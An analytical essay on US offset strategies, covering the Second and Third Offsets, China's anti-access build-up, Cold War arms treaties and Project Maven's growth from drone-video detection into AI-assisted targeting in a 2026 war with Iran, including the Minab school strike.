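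The evidence that the offset raised Soviet costs is weaker. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* cites research showing that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. This does not fit the idea that the American programmes drove Moscow into spending ever more. The programmes may still have hurt the Soviet Union, since a government already at its economic limit might respond to pressure by capping spending. The US defence budget, by contrast, grew by more than 40 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1986. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that the obsolescence of Soviet weapons played "no small role" in the collapse of the Soviet Union, but it offers no evidence beyond the sequence of events.

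### The dispute over the 1991 Gulf War

In 1991 American forces used Second Offset weapons against Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and mostly Soviet equipment. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait within six weeks and lost very few people. Perry wrote soon afterwards that the war showed a "revolutionary advance" in American military capability. Admiral Bill Owens, who later became the second-highest officer in the American military, said the systems acquired since the late 1970s had made victory inevitable.

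Critics accepted that the weapons had worked but doubted that they explained the coalition's victory. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used were guided. Gentile and colleagues list other causes that later research has emphasised, including the Iraqi army's structural weakness and the coalition's unity, leadership and deep logistical support.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, developed the criticism furthest in articles published in 1996 and 1997. He observed that some US Marine units fought in tanks designed around 1960 and lost almost nobody, so the newest technology could not fully explain the low losses. The Iraqis had also made serious mistakes. They piled up sand in front of their vehicles, which gave away their positions without stopping a shell, and their outposts often failed to warn of an approaching attack. Biddle argued that advanced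 weapons make such mistakes much deadlier, so skill and technology multiplied each other's effect. In his view, the same weapons would have achieved much less against an army that dug in properly and kept watch.

Biddle's argument is stronger for a war in Europe. In 1981 GAO had worried most about jamming and radar reflections from cluttered terrain, and Iraq's open desert and weak electronic warfare tested neither seriously. The advocates are more convincing about the size of the gap between armies with a battle network and armies without one. Watts points to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American networks reduced the Iraqi armoured divisions to little more than targets. But Iraq had become weaker by then, so the second war is weaker evidence than it seems.

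Perry still defended precision strike in 1997. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike* reports his reply to a critique of it. He said the critique ignored the civilians and aircrews whom accurate weapons spare, and missed the combined effect of precision weapons, stealth and knowledge of the battlefield. He called this combination a "reconnaissance strike force", which is very close to the Soviet term.

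### How China built A2/AD

Chinese officers also studied the war. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) describes China's plan to mechanise its forces and link them with information technology by 2020 as an attempt to counter the kind of precision warfare the United States demonstrated in 1991. The problem became more urgent in 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to waters near Taiwan during a crisis and China had no good way to threaten them.

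China bought or built weapons to use against the things an American campaign would depend on. The main ones appeared over about 25 years, and some of the dates are approximate.

| Date | Chinese system or event | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | First S-300 air defence missiles arrive from Russia | Aircraft near the coast |
| 1995 | First Kilo-class submarines arrive from Russia | Surface ships |
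| 1995–96 | Test firings of conventional ballistic missiles near Taiwan | Air bases and ports |
| 2007 | Destruction of an old Chinese weather satellite by a missile | Satellites for communication and surveillance |
| About 2010 | DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile becomes operational | Aircraft carriers |
| 2012 | Beidou satellite navigation begins regional service | (Guides China's own weapons) |
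| 2017 | J-20 stealth fighter enters service | Aircraft, including tankers and radar aircraft |

Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, wrote that these investments targeted American vulnerabilities rather than strengths. Wood agrees that China was not simply imitating the United States, though it was copying some things. In 2016 he judged that China was still completing its move to Second Offset technologies such as satellite navigation and stealth, while older aircraft dominated its air force.

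The length of the American advantage depends on what one measures. China fielded a stealth combat aircraft 34 years after the F-117. Beidou offered worldwide service in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. But China could make the American network dangerous to use near the Chinese coast without matching it. In its main strategy review of 2010, the Pentagon told the Navy and Air Force to develop a joint way of fighting through A2/AD defences, and in 2013 a congressional commission found that China's modernisation was already altering the security balance in the region. Measured by China's ability to threaten American operations near its coast, the advantage lasted about 20 years from the Gulf War.

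The American advantage might have ended sooner if China had been richer in 1991, and lasted longer if the United States had been more attentive. After 2001 the American military concentrated on Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the Army's largest modernisation programme and ended work on a new stealth bomber. Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the Third Offset, later told RAND researchers that the military had "stuck its head in the sand" about other potential adversaries.

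### The treaties of 1987 and 1990

Two arms control agreements from the end of the Cold War affected the forces of the Second Offset. One was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Despite the treaty's name, the ban included missiles with conventional warheads, because they can look the same as nuclear missiles from outside. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let inspectors visit each other's bases, which the National Security Council had thought extremely difficult in 1953. A total ban was easier to check than a limit on numbers, because finding a single banned missile was enough to prove a violation.

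The INF Treaty ruled out precise conventional strikes with ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, but it did not restrict missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. This suited the United States, which was strong in all three. China never joined the treaty, and its DF-21D anti-ship missile falls within the range banned for Washington and Moscow. The United States withdrew in August 2019 over a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty, and President Trump had also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty forbade.

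The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, removed by agreement the Soviet advantage in numbers that had prompted the Second Offset. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had to give up far more than NATO. The Soviet Union accepted this while the Pact was falling apart and Soviet forces were moving thousands of tanks east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. Inspectors checked compliance by counting the weapons, which are large and hard to hide. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

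Neither treaty limited precision guidance. A limit would have been very hard to verify, because guidance consists of a sensor, electronics and fins that technicians can attach to an ordinary bomb. The American JDAM, first used in 1999, is such a kit, and a satellite photograph of a bomb store cannot show how many kits are inside. The electronics also had many civilian uses, so governments could not have counted chips as they counted missile silos.

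The two governments had little reason to limit guided weapons in any case. The United States had built its strategy on its lead in guidance, and the Soviet Union never reached the parity in guided weapons that had made the nuclear agreements of 1972 possible. Many people in the West also saw accurate conventional weapons as a safer alternative to nuclear ones, so disarmament campaigns were unlikely to target them. There was still a case for limits. Watts concluded that guided weapons and battle networks had strengthened attackers more than defenders, because an attacker who fires enough guided weapons at once can usually get one or two through. Two rivals with such weapons would each have an incentive to fire first in a crisis, as with MIRVs on land-based missiles.

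## What the Third Offset set out to do, 2014 to 2018

Robert Work had been thinking about wars between well-armed robotic forces for more than a decade before he returned to the Pentagon in 2014. After retiring from the Marines as an artillery colonel in 2001, he joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. In the late 1990s, the center had run a series of wargames with Andrew Marshall's Pentagon office against a large opponent modelled on a rising China and armed to keep American ships and aircraft away. The games made heavy use of unmanned vehicles. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, a former aide to Work, says such games were something of an intellectual foundation for the Third Offset.

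Work was the Navy's second-ranking civilian from 2009 to 2013 and then ran another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2014 he and his colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They argued that America's near-monopoly on guided weapons was ending, that civilian industry would drive the next military revolution, and that other countries might exploit it faster than the slow-moving Pentagon.

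The name came from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth aircraft, posted on YouTube that same month. Kaminski described how the United States had twice used technology to offset Soviet advantages, and according to Gentile and colleagues, this gave Work the narrative "hook" he needed. Before taking office as deputy secretary on 1 May, Work visited Kaminski, Marshall and William Perry to ask how they had done it. Grant told the RAND team that Work learned from the Second Offset that senior leaders had to drive the change and aim it at a specific military problem, but also had to start small because the services had already committed their money years ahead.

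Work described the military problem in December 2015 in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015). American forces would have to break into a distant region under accurate long-range missile fire and then fight an opponent as well equipped as themselves, all under cyber and electronic attack. Eastern Ukraine had given him a glimpse of such a war. Ukrainian commanders reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio. Russian jamming brought down their drones and turned some of their shells into duds.

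### Hagel's announcement

On 15 November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative. He told an audience in California the same day that he expected it to become "a game-changing third 'offset' strategy". Hagel put his deputy secretary, Robert Work, in charge. *Press Note* (FitzGerald and Brimley, 2014) dates the preparations to Work's confirmation. President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days after the speech (CNAS, *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon*, 2014). Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, kept both Work and the initiative.

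The American Institute of Physics's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) reproduced the memo's six points. Hagel wanted a new long-range research programme, more wargames, new ideas for how to fight, better training for leaders and more efficient business practices, and he wanted to involve more parts of the Pentagon. He also expected the initiative's effect on the budget to grow, although he faced possible cuts of almost $1 trillion over ten years.

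The research programme was to look especially at robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. AI was not on Hagel's list, and became central later, largely because of a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside scientists who advise the Pentagon. The Board published the study in June 2016, but Work was already citing it in December 2015, when he said that its members believed AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point, though they could not prove it scientifically. By May 2016, in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he was defining the Third Offset as a hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would bring a new era of cooperation between people and machines.

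Even then, its leaders did not agree on what the Third Offset was. Gentile and colleagues found that some of them, and sometimes Work, did not mind which technologies it used as long as the military also found new ways to fight with them. Carter (2016) called it a set of "technology investment thrusts". Work later told the RAND team that he might have done better to avoid the name "Third Offset", because a duller one would have provoked less opposition.

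### Five technology areas

In his December 2015 speech Work named five "building blocks".

Learning machines would handle problems that are too large or too fast for people. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, for example, already calculates where an incoming rocket will land and does not fire if the rocket will hit empty ground. Work wanted similar speed in electronic warfare. When an American jamming aircraft detected an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew had to bring a recording home to specialists, who might produce a response some time later. DARPA was developing systems to work out the response during the same flight.

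In human-machine collaboration, the machine helps a person make a decision. Work's favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament, which two amateurs with three personal computers won against grandmasters and chess programs. His military example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which combines data from all around the aircraft into one picture for the pilot. The chess example is now dated, because programs play so well that a human partner adds little.

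Assisted human operations meant equipment that helps a person do a physical job, such as wearable electronics, displays in a soldier's line of sight and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared it to a car that beeps when the driver drifts out of lane. He distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which would alter the person. He said adversaries were pursuing enhancement and that this frightened him.

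Human-machine combat teaming pairs crewed and uncrewed vehicles on one mission. The Army had already designed its Apache helicopter to work with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy had designed its P-8 patrol aircraft to work with the Triton drone. Work wanted to go further by having a single commander direct a whole swarm and having large underwater drones release smaller ones.

The fifth area was network-enabled autonomous weapons, which would keep working under cyber and electronic attack. The example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were modifying to find its target without GPS. A person would still choose the target, and Work called these weapons "semi-autonomous" when describing them but "autonomous" when summing up a few minutes later. In his interview with Eliason a year later, he also included hypersonic missiles, lasers and rail guns (which fire projectiles by electromagnetic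 force), so the category had broadened to advanced weapons in general.

A learning network was supposed to connect all five. Work explained it with an attack on a group of warships:

1. American forces fire seven missiles, and one of them flies high to watch how the ships defend themselves.
2. It sees something that is not in its library and reports it over the network.
3. A learning machine works out what the next missiles should do differently.
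4. The mission commander decides whether to make the change.
5. The network updates the software of the next seven missiles before they attack.

Each round of missiles would thus be more effective than the last. But the scheme depended on the link surviving, and Russia and China had invested heavily in breaking such links. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect or protect the network.

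He also expected the two sides to use AI differently. He reasoned that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and would therefore try to automate war completely, as the Soviet Union had planned to do with its reconnaissance-strike complexes. The United States would use machines to make its people more effective. He told Eliason that he was thinking of Iron Man, not the Terminator. He would let machines decide for themselves in cyber defence, electronic warfare and probably missile defence, but not in attack. He said someone would need to check in 30 years how that had gone.

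### Lines of effort

In June 2014 Work, Grant and another aide, Ylli Bajraktari, had organised the initiative into five lines of effort.

One line of effort, called strategy, amounted to a recommendation that the United States treat China and Russia as competitors and possible enemies. This was contentious because the Obama administration still hoped for a friendlier relationship with Beijing. Work and others complained that until its last days the White House would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary. Another line of effort called for new operational concepts, meaning new ways of fighting, from every service. A third covered research, with a revived version of the planning programme that had launched the Second Offset in 1973. The revived programme's work was secret, and Gentile and colleagues say very little about it.

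Wargames were the fourth. Work hoped that officers who had spent their careers preparing to fight one way would discover the need for new weapons by playing, instead of hearing it from him. He and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs from July 2015, moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund. Anyone who wanted a share had to post preliminary results in a common archive, which held more than 250 games by early 2017. Work admitted to Eliason that he had been wrong to assume wargaming in the Pentagon had withered, and that there had been plenty of games but the leaders had not known about them.

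The last line of effort was deciding which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it or at least suspects it exists, but showing it gives the rival time to copy it or find a countermeasure. Work's formula was to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and he wanted competitors to wonder what was "behind the black curtain". That uncertainty may well make an attacker hesitate, but it also invites the kind of guessing that feeds a security dilemma. Work did tell the same audience that the Pentagon was pursuing confidence-building measures with China.

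### The panel, the Breakfast Club and the new offices

The main body was the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. Work chaired it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence, Stephanie O'Sullivan. Every quarter, 15 to 20 senior people met, including representatives of all four services and the regional commands. The panel supervised three trial projects. One used AI to search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles, and another set up a centre where the military and the intelligence agencies could jointly manage satellites under attack. The third was Project Maven, which applied AI to drone video.

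Colonels and civilians of similar rank did the detailed work in the Breakfast Club, which met at 8:30 on two Wednesday mornings a month. Bajraktari estimated that at first a third of its members believed in the Third Offset, a third had been ordered to attend, and the rest were curious sceptics. The club prepared the panel's meetings and looked around the Pentagon for good ideas that had no sponsor. It met next to Work's office, and he would stop by to ask what they had come up with against China that day.

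Carter was responsible for the two best-known offices. He proposed the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015, as a way to reach technology companies that had little interest in military contracts. The CIA's venture capital firm, In-Q-Tel, already took stakes in start-ups, which put some founders off. DIUx offered quick contracts instead. It started slowly, and in May 2016 Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity company. Shah took on a project only if some part of the military would help pay for it, and he said the average time from request to contract was 60 days.

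The projects were small. Navy SEALs, for instance, wanted to protect the first person through a door on a raid, who was often wounded or killed. DIUx introduced them to five MIT engineers, who came up with a pair of drones. One blew the door open, and the other flew in and mapped the room with a laser sensor. The contract cost $1.5 million. Shah told the RAND team that the real value of such work was showing the Pentagon that it could buy things differently, and that the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal without considering it. In August 2018 the Pentagon made the unit permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name.

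Carter had set up the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, when he was deputy secretary, to find new uses for weapons the military already had. In its best-known success, the office adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, so that it could also sink ships. The Navy needed such a weapon because its anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, had a shorter range than newer Russian and Chinese ones. The office also worked on swarms of very small drones and on a fast projectile that ordinary guns could fire at incoming missiles, which might make missile defence cheaper. Its budget reportedly rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

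The Pentagon's cost-assessment office wanted to commission a study of suicide among service members. According to its deputy director at the time, Work refused because he wanted the office to study new capabilities instead.

### How much money it received

Work gave two estimates of spending on the Third Offset as a whole. In December 2015 he told his audience to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget, not $30 billion, for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. In the interview Eliason published in January 2017, Work said the Pentagon had "probably injected about $25 billion" over fiscal years 2016 to 2018.

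The second figure comes to a little over $8 billion a year, or roughly 1.4 percent of a defence budget that Work put at about $600 billion. Both figures are rough, because part of the $25 billion was only planned so far and some of the money would probably have gone to similar projects anyway. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's budget priorities, told the RAND team that the Navy was already developing unmanned vessels, better sensors and longer-range missiles before Work asked for them.

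Work defended the modest sums by arguing that the earlier offsets and the great military innovations of the 1920s and 1930s had all begun when defence budgets were low, and that cheap demonstrations would show where to spend once budgets rose. He told Eliason he expected major shifts of money within three or four years.

### Resistance and the end in 2018

Many of the officials at the panel's early meetings did not believe in it and expected to outlast it. They had heard similar promises in the 1990s and 2000s, under names such as "Transformation" and the "Revolution in Military Affairs". At a meeting in March 2015 Admiral James Winnefeld, Selva's predecessor, told them that stalling would be a mistake. Some changed their minds, including Christine Wormuth, then a senior Pentagon official, who compared the first meetings to being told to eat her vegetables but later decided they were important.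 Selva thought the Islamic State's military success with cheap drones had helped persuade people.

The services resisted most. They feared that paying for new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships, and Work thought they cared too much about numbers. McCarthy replied that the Navy had to keep its existing fleet at sea, and could not afford to redesign it unless somebody decided which missions it should give up. In 2025 Grant told Manea that the Navy and Air Force would not stop planning to fight their way through China's defences, because doing so justified the ships and fighters they loved. Work's team had instead wanted to make those defences irrelevant.

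Grant also describes how his team got around such resistance. They wanted the Army to buy land-based missiles that could sink ships, so they slipped a line into a speech by Hagel recalling that the Army had manned the coastal guns in the 1800s. Grant says this started a discussion inside the Army and made it safer for officers who already liked the idea to support it.

The Third Offset continued only briefly after the change of president in January 2017. James Mattis, the new defense secretary, told Selva that it was not a strategy. He considered it a way to get new capabilities, which might make new strategies possible. Robert Work left in July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, was a former Boeing executive who preferred routine to disruption, and he chaired the panel only once. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club closed as well.

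By then Mattis had issued the 2018 National Defense Strategy, in which he said that competition between states, not terrorism, was now the main concern of American national security. He called China a strategic competitor, listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies, and warned that the American military advantage was eroding. Grant says much of this came from conversations between Work and Mattis.

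### RAND's three yardsticks

Gentile and colleagues judge the Third Offset by whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, whether the 2018 strategy adopted its principles, and whether it helped the Pentagon work with Silicon Valley. In 2020, they thought it was too early to judge the first, though they noted that no offsetting capability had appeared while the initiative lasted. They count it a success on the other two.

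The claim that the Third Offset influenced the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS) is fairly convincing. Elbridge Colby, a senior official in Mattis's Pentagon, told Gentile and colleagues that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset". But they concede they cannot prove a direct link. Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine and China's military growth were pushing officials in the same direction, and Donald Trump had campaigned on confronting China. The evidence also comes largely from interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset and had reason to think well of it.

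The verdict on Silicon Valley seems generous. DIUx gave start-ups a way to sell to the Pentagon and outlived the Third Offset, but its early contracts were tiny by military standards. Gentile and colleagues themselves describe Google's reluctance to continue with Project Maven, after its employees protested, as a blow to the Pentagon's plans.

An offset is meant to gain an advantage over a rival, and only the first yardstick measures that. A government can rewrite its strategy and improve its purchasing without gaining any such advantage.

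### Whether it was a strategy at all

Critics complained from the start that the Third Offset consisted of technology and little else. None of the six points in Hagel's memo, the closest thing it had to a founding document, explained how the United States would win or prevent a war. Nine days after the announcement, James Carafano called it wishful thinking to base a strategy on inventions that nobody yet had. Benjamin Jensen thought officials were spending too much time on exquisite technology without a unifying idea of how to use it. In September 2016, Work said it drove him "crazy" when people equated the Third Offset with AI and autonomy. Hasik replied that Work had talked about almost nothing else in Brussels that April.

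Hasik had some sympathy for gambling on new technology, since the same gamble had succeeded in the Second Offset. But he thought a good strategy needs an economical theory of victory, meaning an explanation of how one side can prevail without losing or spending more than it can bear, and his main complaint was that he could not find one in the Third Offset. He thought AI might even favour China, because American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stores of supplies, which are all good targets for intelligent weapons. He suggested instead that the United States blockade China's sea trade from beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles, which would need no inventions and would hurt China more than the United States.

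Grant and Bajraktari gave different answers to such criticism in 2025. Grant said the Third Offset was a "competitive strategy" to make a Pentagon absorbed in Iraq and Afghanistan think about China again, and was never meant to be a military strategy. He answered the charge of excessive faith in technology by asking what other advantage the United States could have in a war close to China, where it would always be outnumbered.

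In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), Bajraktari insisted that the Third Offset had a theory of victory, which was deterrence by denial. The United States would show that it could find and destroy an invading force faster than the invader could reach its goal. Work had made the same argument in December 2015, so the theory was not invented in hindsight. Hasik's alternative, a blockade, is weaker on this point because it punishes an aggressor slowly and might not stop China from seizing Taiwan in the meantime.

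Neither Bajraktari nor Work really answered the question of cost. Bajraktari described the aim as an advantage that would last decades and cost the other side more than the United States. Yet Work had warned in 2015 that the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". He did not mind rivals copying American advances quickly, as long as the United States stayed ahead. But staying ahead would mean continually paying for new advances while rivals paid less to copy them, and Work never showed that the United States could do this more cheaply than China.

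Eleven years after Hagel's speech, Bajraktari, one of the Third Offset's organisers, told Manea that AI, autonomy and human-machine teaming were still the right technologies. He said any new offset should put them into service quickly and in large numbers rather than look for another technological revolution. He thus regarded most of that work as still to be done.

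## Project Maven, from drone video to wartime targeting

On 26 April 2017, in his last months at the Pentagon, Robert Work signed the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). It created the team better known as Project Maven, one of the three trial projects of his Third Offset panel. Work told the team to field software that could find and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them. The first users would be analysts supporting the war against the Islamic State. He wanted the team to add new software to existing military systems in "90-day sprints" and to send him a first progress report within five days.

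The Pentagon was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could study only a fraction of one drone's output. Much of the work was counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and nobody looked at most of the footage. Counting cars seemed to fit the advice of outside experts, who had told the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that offered plenty of data and put no lives at risk, so that an occasional failure would do little harm.

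Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. In a 2017 Department of Defense news article, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

### How the software finds an object

Maven's first product was a detection model, a neural network that learns from examples to recognise objects in images. People made the examples by hand, marking objects in frames of drone video and labelling each one as one of 38 classes that mattered in the war against the Islamic State. During training, the model predicts what a frame contains, and the training software compares the prediction with the human labels and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can mark objects in frames that nobody has labelled.

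By December 2017 the team and its contractors had labelled more than 150,000 images, and they hoped to reach a million by the end of January. They needed so many because a truck looks different when filmed from another height or angle, or in a crowded street. They also had to build their own clusters of graphics processors, since the Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on cloud computing that was no use for training AI.

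A detection model normally gives each object a confidence score, and the developers set the minimum score that triggers an alert to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms, which are a particular problem when the objects are rare. Suppose a day's footage shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are the type an analyst is looking for. A model that finds 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Because more than half of the alerts are wrong, reviewing them takes the analyst real work. Allen also warned that an enemy might fool such a model by changing an image in ways no person would notice, or by tampering with the training data.

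Analysts began using Maven on real missions in early December 2017, just over six months after it was funded. The project had cost about $70 million. Its developers had given analysts rough early versions and fixed them in response to complaints, which was unusual in a department where projects normally take years. Allen called the success "frankly incredible", citing the speed of delivery and users' praise, but he gave no figures for how often the model was right.

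People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct detection. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers and blew off the arm of a third man, Barakat, who said friends had been driving him home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people wrongly treated its occupants as a threat.

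### From a detector to a targeting system

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, does much more than find objects in video. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, describes one of its simpler uses. The military has often struggled to see where its own units are, because the location data comes from many separate systems. Maven combines the data on one map, and users can then add other information in layers. Targeting works on the same principle:

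1. Satellites, drones, radars and other sensors send in data, and detection models mark objects of interest.
2. Maven combines these detections with intelligence reports and with the records the military already holds on each site.
3. Staff use Maven to draw up a list of proposed targets.
4. People review the list, and a commander decides what to strike.

In 2017 an analyst checking Maven's work could watch the same video the model had processed and see whether a truck it had detected was there. Someone reviewing a proposed target has to judge a conclusion drawn from many sources, some of them years old. The proposal can be wrong even if the detection models work perfectly, because someone may have entered bad information in a database long before.

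Officials still say that Maven neither adds nor removes targets by itself and that human commanders authorise every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a news report based largely on Bloomberg's coverage. That is consistent with Cukor's assurance, but much now depends on how carefully people check the software's recommendations.

### From Google to a program of record

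Google supplied some of the early detection software. *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (sdquebec.ca, July 2018) recounts how, within a year of Work's memo, details of Google's role spread among its employees and then reached the public. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. But in June 2018 it decided not to renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

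The employees had reason to doubt that Maven would remain a tool for counting cars. Six months earlier, Allen, who admired the project, had pointed out that the same video could help decide whether a person was taking part in the fighting and was therefore open to attack. The employees' protest led Google to leave the project but did not stop it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Palantir then stepped in.

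A routine budget delay then held up Maven's transfer within the Pentagon. In 2022 the Pentagon was splitting up the project and moving parts of it from the intelligence undersecretary's office, where Work had put it, to a new Chief Digital and AI Office. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that the move had stalled because Congress had not passed a full budget. A stopgap law kept spending at the old level and did not fund new moves of this kind. The office's deputy chief called this "really the one thing" holding up the transition.

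Until 2024 the Palantir system was a prototype with a limited number of users. In May of that year the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the system to thousands of users in five of the military's major commands and on the Joint Staff. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026, almost nine years after Work's memo and in the first weeks of the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a continuing line in the budget.

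For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*. That is more than three times the value of the original five-year contract.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, a result he called "magic on the battlefield" (Harper, 2026).

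The doubling shows that the military wanted the system or that commanders told their staffs to use it, but not how well the system works.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which is about one every 86 seconds. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a slightly different count of 13,500 American strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. Strikes can outnumber targets because one target may need several.

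Reviewers could have had more than four minutes to check each target, because many people can check targets at the same time. Ten teams each working eight hours a day would have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred teams would have had well over two hours. In Harper's account, neither official said how many people reviewed targets, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.

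Better evidence of hurried review comes from people who know the process. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing the intelligence behind a strike was "exceedingly small". People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Shorter preparation is not necessarily worse, because if software does the clerical work, staff could in principle use the time they save for checking. But under orders for a massive opening attack, they seem to have used it to strike more targets instead.

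The total also doesn't measure how accurately targets were identified. A missile that hits its aim point adds one to the count whether the building held a headquarters or a classroom.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. Yet O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. Stanley conceded that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last and had not organised its supplies for months or years of fighting. Maven may well have helped its users strike more targets in less time, as they wanted, but the war has not shown that this is enough to defeat a country.

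Iran was also an easier opponent than the ones Work had in mind, since it could do much less than China to jam, hack or blind the American battle network. The campaign is therefore a limited test of Maven, much as the 1991 Gulf War was of precision weapons.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts run as high as 175. By 11 March, the Pentagon's own early findings pointed to an American "targeting error", according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

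The most detailed explanation comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises the findings at length. Its title overstates them, because the officials described AI as one of several failures.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 the school apparently had separate entrances and a wall between it and the compound. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

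Maven then included the site among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date intelligence, but it did not. No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site. Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its staff for that work by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

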